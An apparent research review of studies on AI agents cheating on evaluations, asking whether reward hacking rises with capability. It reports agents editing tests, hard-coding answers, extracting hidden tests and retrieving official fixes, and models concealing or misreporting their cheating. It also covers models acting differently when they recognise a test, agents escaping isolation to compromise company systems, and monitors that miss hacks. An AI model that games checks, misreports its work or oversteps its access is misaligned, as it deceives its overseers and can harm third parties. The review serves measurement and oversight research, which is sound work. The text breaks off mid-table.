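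When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent, while the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent. Letting agents end the task by asking for human help greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI models, from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

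Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only did not lower those scores. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but agents could still write special cases into their programs.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 could recognise cheating from a transcript. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the programming problems, but on the bug-fixing tasks Sonnet 4 caught only 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In one case, an agent had to make a database tool stop using outdated option names, but a test passed only if the outdated name took priority. The agent satisfied the test and described the change as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

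### Cheating on problems with honest solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and a folder containing most of the tests and the script that ran them. The study counted an agent as reward hacking if it wrote the expected answers into its program, read them from the test file or tampered with the tests. A person reviewed the cases flagged by an AI judge or by a check for edited test files.

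Nine of the problems were ambiguous, and their tests rejected some valid answers. Hacking was rare on the other 145. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to one problem, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers to three. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, modified the test script once. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

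Claude Code's rate depends heavily on the definition of reward hacking. For 20.7 percent of the unambiguous problems, it wrote what the researchers call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. They considered these solutions undesirable but did not count them as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1 to 22.8 percent, and Codex's only from 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

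In a May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues reported results for ten models tested in the same set-up, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found no significant trend in hacking by release date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking on the unambiguous problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than Sonnet 3.7 on the ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less often, which is consistent with the ImpossibleBench result.

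Hacking is so rare on the benchmark that a modest trend could easily go unnoticed. Distinguishing a 1 percent rate from a 3 percent rate with reasonable confidence would take about 760 problems per model. The problems also stayed the same while models improved, so the researchers couldn't rule out that newer models cheat just as often on harder tasks.

### Looking up the official fix

Evidence that cheating has increased among Claude models comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real bugs that developers had already fixed. Another model reviewed each attempt but was not shown whether it had passed. It classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the official fix instead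 of working it out.

Cursor then removed the projects' histories, blocked most network access and ran the tests again. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop in score grew with each Claude Opus release but not from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The table gives results at the highest effort level tested for each model.

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
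| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, doesn't fit a trend of more capable models cheating more. It had the lowest score with restricted access but the second-largest drop. On SWE-bench Pro, its score fell by 20.7 points, compared with 14.1 for Opus 4.8. On the Multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8's score fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points at the three lower effort settings and by more than 8 at the two highest.

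A drop in score can understate how often a model cheats. Opus 4.8 passed 87.1 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks with normal access, so if 63 percent of those successes used the official fix, it retrieved the fix and passed on about 55 percent of all tasks. Restricting access lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had used the fix without it. The small drop for Opus 4.6 may therefore mean that it seldom looked for fixes, or that it looked for them but rarely needed them.

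Looking up a fix is also less clearly wrong than editing a test after being told not to. A developer with a broken program would usually be glad to find an existing fix. Jain's main objection is that the benchmark score then no longer measures coding ability, though Jain notes that some evaluations may reasonably allow such searches.

### Security tasks

Cheating was much more common in a study by Dreadnode, a security company. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security exercises. With a neutral prompt, all but one model cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1 percent of attempts passed honestly.

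Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found much lower rates, including one that reported cheating in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. When Dreadnode also counted unsuccessful attempts to cheat, the average rate rose to 33.0 percent of all attempts. Cheated passes made up 15.4 percent of all attempts, so slightly less than half of the attempts to cheat ended in a pass.

Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still cheated in some of their passes, and an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating in four models. These averages show that cheating is widespread, but not whether stronger models cheat more.

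*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in the institute's security tests tried to cheat, but that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating. It detected cheating with an AI monitor that it had checked against known cases, and treats the results as lower limits because the monitor can miss cheating.

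The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 attempts per model. The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI concludes that training methods, including training intended to make models behave well, substantially affect cheating.

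Asking the models about their behavior was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### METR's findings from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reported cheating in its tests for more than a year. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, it hacked in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often, including every run of one task.

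The difference may come from the scoring code, which the agent could read in full on RE-Bench. This made the scoring easier to exploit and may have alerted the agent that it could do so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run the agents.

METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, but it had not measured the rate across models. It also found that o3 could identify some of its own behaviour as cheating. After o3 planned one exploit, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

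Simple instructions hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80 percent of runs, both with the original prompt and when METR told it not to cheat. Rogero, who lists METR's other results, gives a figure of 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance. The strict ImpossibleBench prompt may have worked better on o3 because it also included instructions for what to do when a test was wrong.

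METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers tests from February and March. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by elaborate methods. The same model had lost less than one point when Cursor restricted its access, so a good result on one test doesn't rule out frequent cheating on another.

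In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, software that lets a model alternate between reasoning and taking actions. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task prohibited as cheating. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

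The cheating made it hard to measure Sol's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half of the time. Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

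This record is weak evidence that more capable models cheat more. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, so a jump in ability is unlikely to explain its unusual cheating rate. In AISI's security tests, Sol's cheating rate was between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### Low rates in the newest models

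In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan reported very low cheating rates for some of the strongest public models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the ranking and lists what Gray Swan counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

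| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest rates. Four models with publicly available weights had rates from 16.6 to 44.1 percent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4 and 50 percent.

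These results make it hard to argue that frontier models must cheat more as they improve. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are far more capable than the models of 2025, and both rarely cheated in these scenarios. But a low rate on this test doesn't mean they would rarely cheat on METR's long tasks or on impossible ones. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because models might have learned to avoid detection.

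### Capability, developer or model family?

The studies disagree about the direction of the trend, even when they include models from the same developers.

| Source | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Impossible programming tasks | Any pass | Up with capability overall, but down in newer Claude models |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard programming problems | Hard-coding answers or tampering with tests | None over time overall, but down in Claude reasoning models |
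| Jain | Bugs with public fixes | Retrieving the fix | Up in Claude Opus models, but no similar rise in GPT models |
| AISI | Security exercises | Leaving the task's scope or breaking its rules | None with capability |
| METR | Software tasks of varied length | Exploiting bugs or using prohibited strategies | Highest detected rate in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent tasks | Tampering, defeating the goal's purpose or crossing a boundary | Lowest rates in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models |

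The claim that cheating generally rises with capability has the least support. ImpossibleBench provides the clearest evidence for it, but its comparison covers only eight models from 2025 and counts only successful cheating. AISI found no such trend, and SpecBench, described in the last section, suggests the opposite. Thaman found only a weak correlation across 13 models.

Combining results from different developers' models can also create a trend that no single developer's models follow. Suppose one developer's models score 40 and 50 on capability and cheat in 10 and 5 percent of attempts, while another's score 60 and 70 and cheat in 50 and 40 percent. Each developer's stronger model cheats less than its weaker one. But across all four models, the correlation between capability and cheating is about 0.8, because the second developer's models are both stronger and more prone to cheat. The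 ImpossibleBench results partly follow this pattern, since cheating rose with capability overall but fell in the newer Claude models.

Comparing models within one family removes some of this confusion, and in several of these comparisons the newer models cheated less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's tasks, and newer Claude models also improved on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. But Cursor's results suggest that Claude Opus models relied more on retrieved fixes with each release from 4.6 to 4.8. Training may have discouraged the models from tampering with tests but not from searching for public answers.

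Developers differ widely on some tests, but their ranking isn't stable. OpenAI had the model with the highest detected cheating rate on METR's tasks in June 2026 and the one with the lowest rate on Gray Swan's in December. Because both the tasks and the models changed, these results can't show how much OpenAI's models improved. Within a single test, Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing the model.

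The most likely explanation is that training affects these rates more than capability does. But an exploit rate depends on both a model's ability to cheat and its tendency to do so, so a fall in the rate doesn't mean newer models have fewer ways to cheat.

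## Why do the measured trends disagree?

An exploit rate depends on the tasks and the measurement as well as the model, so two careful studies can find opposite trends. For a hack to appear in a study's results, six things normally have to happen. The task has a flaw, the model needs the flaw because it can't do the task honestly, it notices the flaw, it is able to use it, it chooses to, and the measurement catches it. If each letter stands for the chance of one step once the earlier steps have happened, then

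measured rate = f × n × a × u × c × m.

| Factor | Likely change as models become more capable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f: the task has a flaw | None on a fixed test | Designers create the flaws, though new tools can add openings |
| n: the model needs it | Falls | The model solves more tasks honestly |
| a: the model notices it | Rises | The model understands more of its surroundings |
| u: the model can use it | Rises, then levels off | The chance can't exceed 100 percent |
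| c: the model chooses to use it | Could go either way | Training and instructions have large effects |
| m: the measurement catches it | Falls unless checking improves | Skilled exploits can look like honest work |

A test can have more flaws when the model is allowed to do more. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that letting an agent run code gives it many new unintended ways to solve a test.

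A model can also notice an exploit without being able to use it well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models began to exploit some biases in the reward as early as step 68 and others as late as step 478. They found a bias sooner if answers that happened to fit it also tended to be good. How far they could then exploit it depended on how well they could produce the pattern it favoured.

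The factor c is the model's propensity, and its direction is the hardest to predict. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly stopped Llama 3 8B Instruct from using exploits it understood.

### How a rate can halve while propensity doubles

Suppose two models take a test in which every task has a flaw that either model can notice and use, and the researchers catch every hack. The weaker model solves 60 percent of the tasks honestly and hacks a quarter of the rest, so its exploit rate is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent. The stronger model solves 90 percent honestly and hacks half of the rest, so its exploit rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. The stronger model's exploit rate is half as high, even though its propensity to hack the tasks it doesn't solve honestly is twice as high.

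The stronger model would have to hack every task it couldn't solve to reach the weaker model's rate. If it solved 95 percent of the tasks, hacking all the rest would give a rate of only 5 percent. A test that a model has nearly mastered is therefore a poor measure of its propensity to hack.

The comparison changes on harder tasks, even if both propensities stay the same.

| Tasks | Weaker model: solved honestly | Weaker model: exploit rate | Stronger model: solved honestly | Stronger model: exploit rate |
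|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Impossible | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

The stronger model hacks half as often as the weaker one, equally often, or twice as often, depending only on the tasks. This could partly explain why hacking generally rose with capability in ImpossibleBench but showed no trend in EvilGenie, where most problems had honest solutions. Real results will be less clear-cut, because repeated failure also seems to raise some models' propensity to hack.

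A fixed benchmark becomes easier as models improve, so a falling exploit rate may mean that models now hack on harder tasks outside the benchmark instead. People also tend to give stronger models harder work. In the example, a company that moves from the weaker model on easy tasks to the stronger model on hard ones sees its exploit rate double from 10 to 20 percent. On a benchmark of the easy tasks, the rate halves over the same period.

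OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some evidence of this concentration on hard tasks. In one cybersecurity test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with each other without permission during the incident. This suggests that an average over all the tasks would hide how much of the trouble involved the hard ones, although the 93 percent figure isn't a hacking rate.

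The formula is too strict in one respect, since models sometimes hack tasks they could have solved. If s is the share of tasks a model can solve honestly, its exploit rate is

s × (hack rate on those tasks) + (1 − s) × (hack rate on the others).

Suppose both models in the example also take a shortcut on 10 percent of the easy tasks they can solve. The weaker model's hacking rate rises by 6 points to 16 percent, and the stronger model's rises by 9 points to 14 percent. Hacking for convenience makes up a larger share of the total as models improve. This may be why Cursor's audit found a rising trend among Claude Opus models, since Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for many bugs that it could apparently have fixed itself.

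### When mitigation rises with capability

Comparisons across developers have a further problem, because the developers with the most capable models may also work hardest to prevent cheating. Suppose the log-odds of cheating rise by p for each unit of capability and fall by q for each unit of mitigation, and each extra unit of capability comes with k units of mitigation. The slope across developers is then

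p − qk.

With p = 0.5, q = 1 and k = 0.8, the slope is −0.3, so cheating appears to fall with capability even though capability alone would increase it. If developers of weaker models put more effort into mitigation instead, k is negative and the trend looks steeper than the effect of capability alone.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates, which could reflect either greater capability or greater mitigation effort. Cawley (2026) also covers these rates in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

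AISI's security tests suggest that the developer matters. In addition to the rates above, The Next Web reports 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The two Anthropic models average 8.5 percent, and the three OpenAI models average 12.7 percent. If the runs were independent, that difference would be more than three standard errors, while the two Anthropic models would differ by less than one standard error. But the runs shared tasks, so the uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies.

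Even comparisons within one developer's models have this problem, because its training methods change from one release to the next.

### What counts as a hack

The trend can also depend on which stage of a hack researchers count. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in computer systems, uses an AI judge to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt. Attempts include actions such as looking for solution files, which mostly don't affect the outcome. A score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, and an exploit that also earns the reward counts as a success. The same runs therefore have separate rates for attempts, exploits and successes.

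The rates of attempted and successful hacks can move in opposite directions. If a weak model attempts a hack in 20 percent of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, it hacks successfully in 2 percent of runs. If a strong model attempts a hack in only 10 percent of runs but succeeds in half of those attempts, it hacks successfully in 5 percent of runs.

Measured rates also depend on how thoroughly researchers look for cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the security benchmark that Dreadnode later audited. Dreadnode found cheated passes in about fifty times that share of attempts. Stricter prompts also shifted the cheating from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a monitor that checked only web searches would have made the reduction in cheating look larger than it was.

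False alarms distort the measured rate more as hacking becomes rarer. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of hacks but also flags 2 percent of honest attempts. A true rate of 10 percent gives a measured rate of 9.8 percent, while a true rate of 1 percent gives 2.8 percent. A tenfold fall in hacking would look like a fall of about 3.5-fold, and about 70 percent of the flags at the lower rate would be false alarms.

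In one test, the software that runs the agent had little clear effect on hacking rates. *BAITBENCH* compared each model's native agent software with another program, OpenCode. GPT-5.4 hacked about 5 percentage points more often in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 4 points less often, but the intervals for both differences included zero.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models may cheat less when they know they are being tested, which would lower c during tests but not elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) examined this in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. The only change was an extra line at the start of the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

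| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line reduced the odds of cheating about sevenfold for Fable 5.2, but only by a factor of 1.2 for its predecessor. As a result, cheating fell by 46 points from the older version to the newer one when the line was included, and by 23 points when it wasn't. A developer who tests models on obvious benchmarks could therefore overestimate how much they have improved.

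peralice describes the result as very tentative. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment. Testing was expensive, so it used only the prompt change that had seemed most revealing in an earlier experiment. The added line is also far more explicit than the clues in most tests. The post originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice became less sure of that and changed the title, referring readers to a comment.

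The line may have worked partly as an instruction, because a model that reads about a benchmark of agent behaviour may infer that the rules matter, even if it isn't hiding anything. The 34 percent rate may not represent ordinary use either, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line.

Other results from peralice suggest that Fable 5.2 had not stopped exploiting flaws. On an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while the next-lowest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 percent. Some of the graders' flags initially looked like mistakes, but Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with known flaws after peralice raised the target score. Overall, it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

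Anthropic's audits also suggest that awareness of tests is increasing. A reviewer uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, so researchers cannot use the figures to correct an exploit rate.

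### Safe behaviour that comes from misunderstanding

A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand its situation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tests from 2017, for language models. Some of the tests give the agent a proxy reward and record the true reward without showing it to the agent.

One test measures whether an agent resists interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.3, close to the estimated maximum, while GPT-5-mini earned −17.8. But the Qwen model had misidentified the tile that triggers the interruption as an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, inferred that it must have picked the object up. A more capable model might identify the tile correctly and avoid it. Measured safety would then fall with capability, even though the Qwen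 model's high score came from a mistake rather than from accepting interruption.

A small gap between the observed and hidden rewards can be just as misleading. In a test about watering tomatoes, Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of hacking. But the estimated maximum was about 55 for the observed reward and 15 for the hidden one, so the model had done poorly at both the exploit and the intended task.

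Some of the measured hacking may also be confusion, because the prompts didn't state the goal. In a boat race where the agent should complete laps, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt stated this goal. Çağatan and Zhao argue that unclear instructions were not the main problem, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 48.4 without being told the goal. But stating it closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

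Some apparent hacks could also be honest mistakes. Roth and colleagues compare such mistakes to that of a child who knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but still puts a large disc on a small one. They argue that their models usually hacked on purpose, because the models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and used the same hack repeatedly.

The evidence from *BAITBENCH* is less clear. Of 681 runs that two AI judges labelled as reward hacking, agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in 404 (59 percent). In another 225, they discussed only general concerns such as overfitting, in which a model fits its data too closely to work on new data. Some of those runs may show poor data analysis rather than deliberate cheating. But the agents may still have cheated knowingly in others, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their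 written reasoning.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also found the evidence limited in a wider review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the property's full scope, and produced findings that would apply in real use.

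They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They based this on two studies, which both found that models could go from simple gaming to tampering directly with their reward. But the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that this would happen under natural conditions. Across all eight properties, no study rated highly for how well its findings would apply in real use.

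The review by Uuk and colleagues can't settle whether hacking rises with capability, because two studies are too few to show a trend and it covers models only up to mid-2025. They also rated situational awareness, which includes a model's recognition of its circumstances, "weakly implausible", but warn that this rating was the most sensitive to how they scored the studies. The newer results for Fable 5.2 give some reason to doubt that the rating still holds.

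### Why frequency is not severity

An exploit rate counts a hard-coded test answer the same as an attack on another company's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says attempts to cheat on the tests were a primary cause, although the intrusion did not improve the models' scores.

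A measure based on scores would therefore have missed this misbehaviour. OpenAI says that most hacks are still simple shortcuts, but that they have become more complex as models have become more capable. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its frequency stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

A model that exploits flaws less often can still do more harm if a few of its exploits are severe, and a test may miss those few. Suppose a weaker model exploits flaws in 10 percent of attempts, and each exploit does one unit of harm. A stronger model does so in 5 percent of attempts, but one in 1,000 of its exploits does 10,000 units of harm, while the rest do one unit each. Over 1,000 attempts, the weaker model does 100 units of harm on average and the stronger one about 550. A test with 475 attempts, the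 number AISI used for each model, would contain only about 24 exploits by the stronger model, and there is a 98 percent chance that none of them would be severe.

Severe attempts may also occur mostly in unusual conditions. AISI once misconfigured a security test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. A benchmark that removes broken tasks to keep its scores fair would also remove cases like this.

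### A study that would separate the factors

A better experiment would vary capability and mitigation independently. Researchers could take several sizes of one model family and train two versions of each, with and without measures against cheating. They could also save copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Each model would then attempt the same tasks under four conditions:

1. **No flaw:** the success rate shows how often the model can do the task honestly.
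2. **A flaw and an ordinary prompt:** this gives the usual exploit rate.
3. **A flaw and permission to look for it:** this shows how often the model can find and use the flaw when it tries.
4. **A flaw that the prompt explains and permits:** this shows how often the model can use the flaw once it knows about it.

Suppose the exploit rates in the last three conditions are 15, 60 and 80 percent. The model can use 80 percent of the flaws, finds three quarters of those when it looks, and exploits a quarter of the ones it could find and use. That last figure depends on both whether the model notices a flaw and whether it chooses to exploit it, because a model may overlook flaws when nobody asks it to search. Researchers could examine its reasoning or question it afterwards, but AISI's results show that neither method is reliable alone.

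EleutherAI's experiment already included versions of the second and third conditions. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B did about equally well when asked to look for exploits, but only GPT-OSS 20B still used them often when not asked.

The tasks should cover a range of difficulty so that researchers can compare models at the same honest success rate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, raises two questions: how often models hack only after honest attempts fail, and how often they hack tasks they could have solved. Recording when each exploit begins would help answer the first, and testing models on the version of the task without a flaw would help answer the second.

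To study evaluation awareness, researchers could randomly add a line about a benchmark, a line about a real user who depends on the work, or no line. They could also set up the planted flaws to log each use automatically, which would show how many hacks a monitor misses. They should record the harm from each exploit separately from the number of exploits.

The study would need about 385 usable opportunities per model to detect a difference between propensities of 40 and 50 percent with 80 percent reliability. If a model can find and use the flaw in 60 percent of tasks, that means about 640 attempts per model in the ordinary condition alone, and more if attempts on the same task tend to have the same outcome.

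*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends that researchers report what they count as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made and how they decided what was a hack. It also recommends that they check whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole. The survey warns against pooling hacking rates from different studies or treating differences between models as an effect of scale.

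A model may recognise planted flaws as traps. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of Goodhart Labs' environments but did exploit a flawed programming task from an ordinary benchmark. The study should therefore include some tasks with flaws nobody planted, even though researchers would have to find and check those exploits by hand.

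## Can checking improve as fast as the models being checked?

A stronger model can find more ways to fool its grader, but developers can strengthen the grader too. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says the goal is to make people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

Suppose a hack succeeds unless the grader catches it, a caught hack earns no reward, and the grader accepts every correct honest solution. Hacking then earns more reward on average than honest work whenever the grader's miss rate is higher than the model's honest success rate. If the model solves 35 percent of its tasks honestly, the grader has to catch more than 65 percent of hacks for honest work to earn more.

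As a model improves, it solves more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, but its hacks may become harder to catch. If developers keep giving it harder tasks, so that its honest success rate stays about the same, whether hacking grows depends on the share of hacks the grader misses. Hacking should decrease if the grader improves faster than the model's ability to fool it, stay level if the two improve at the same rate, and increase if the grader falls behind.

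### Does a bigger grader help?

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation, which is encouraging. But they trained all their reward models on labels from the same gold model. Publicly available reward models differ in training as well as size, and size predicts their quality much less reliably.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was good, and the other had a flaw that a reward model might overlook, such as false authority, a missing step of reasoning, flattery or a polished reply to a different question. For the legal and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini created the flawed versions by adding one flaw to each while keeping the length about the same.

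| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model came third. In Liu and colleagues' table, it beat each of the top two models on six of the 13 kinds of flaw, tied on two and lost on five, although they write that it did worse than both on most kinds. It fell behind mainly on off-topic answers. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model scored 10 points higher, so size may well help when the training is similar.

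Liu and colleagues also improved the reward models without enlarging or retraining them. They took good answers and flawed ones that had fooled a model, found the directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two, and removed those directions from the final calculation of the score. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the models then preferred the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often. But the benchmark uses fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't measure how well the repair would hold up when a policy is trained against the repaired models.

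Wrong answers can also become harder to catch as the models writing them improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and check each other's solutions. Checkers caught fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Using a stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty. With strong solvers, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o sometimes added no more as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The solvers had not been trained to get past the checkers, and wrong answers from a model that had been could be even harder to catch.

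### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured both sides of the race on the same scale. They had language models play games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat it, called Houdini. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

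1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it 9 percent.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers. They expected a model's rating in the game to stay flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rise in a straight line as capability increases, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

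On the straight part, let each extra point of general capability add m_G points to a Guard's rating and m_H to Houdini's. If the Guard has general capability g and Houdini is Δ points ahead, the difference between their ratings is

G − H = A + (m_G − m_H)g − m_H × Δ,

where A is a constant for the game. A developer who always checks a new model with the previous one keeps Δ roughly constant while g rises. Oversight then improves if m_G is larger than m_H, holds steady if they are equal, and deteriorates if m_H is larger.

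| Game | Houdini's aim | Who gains more from capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
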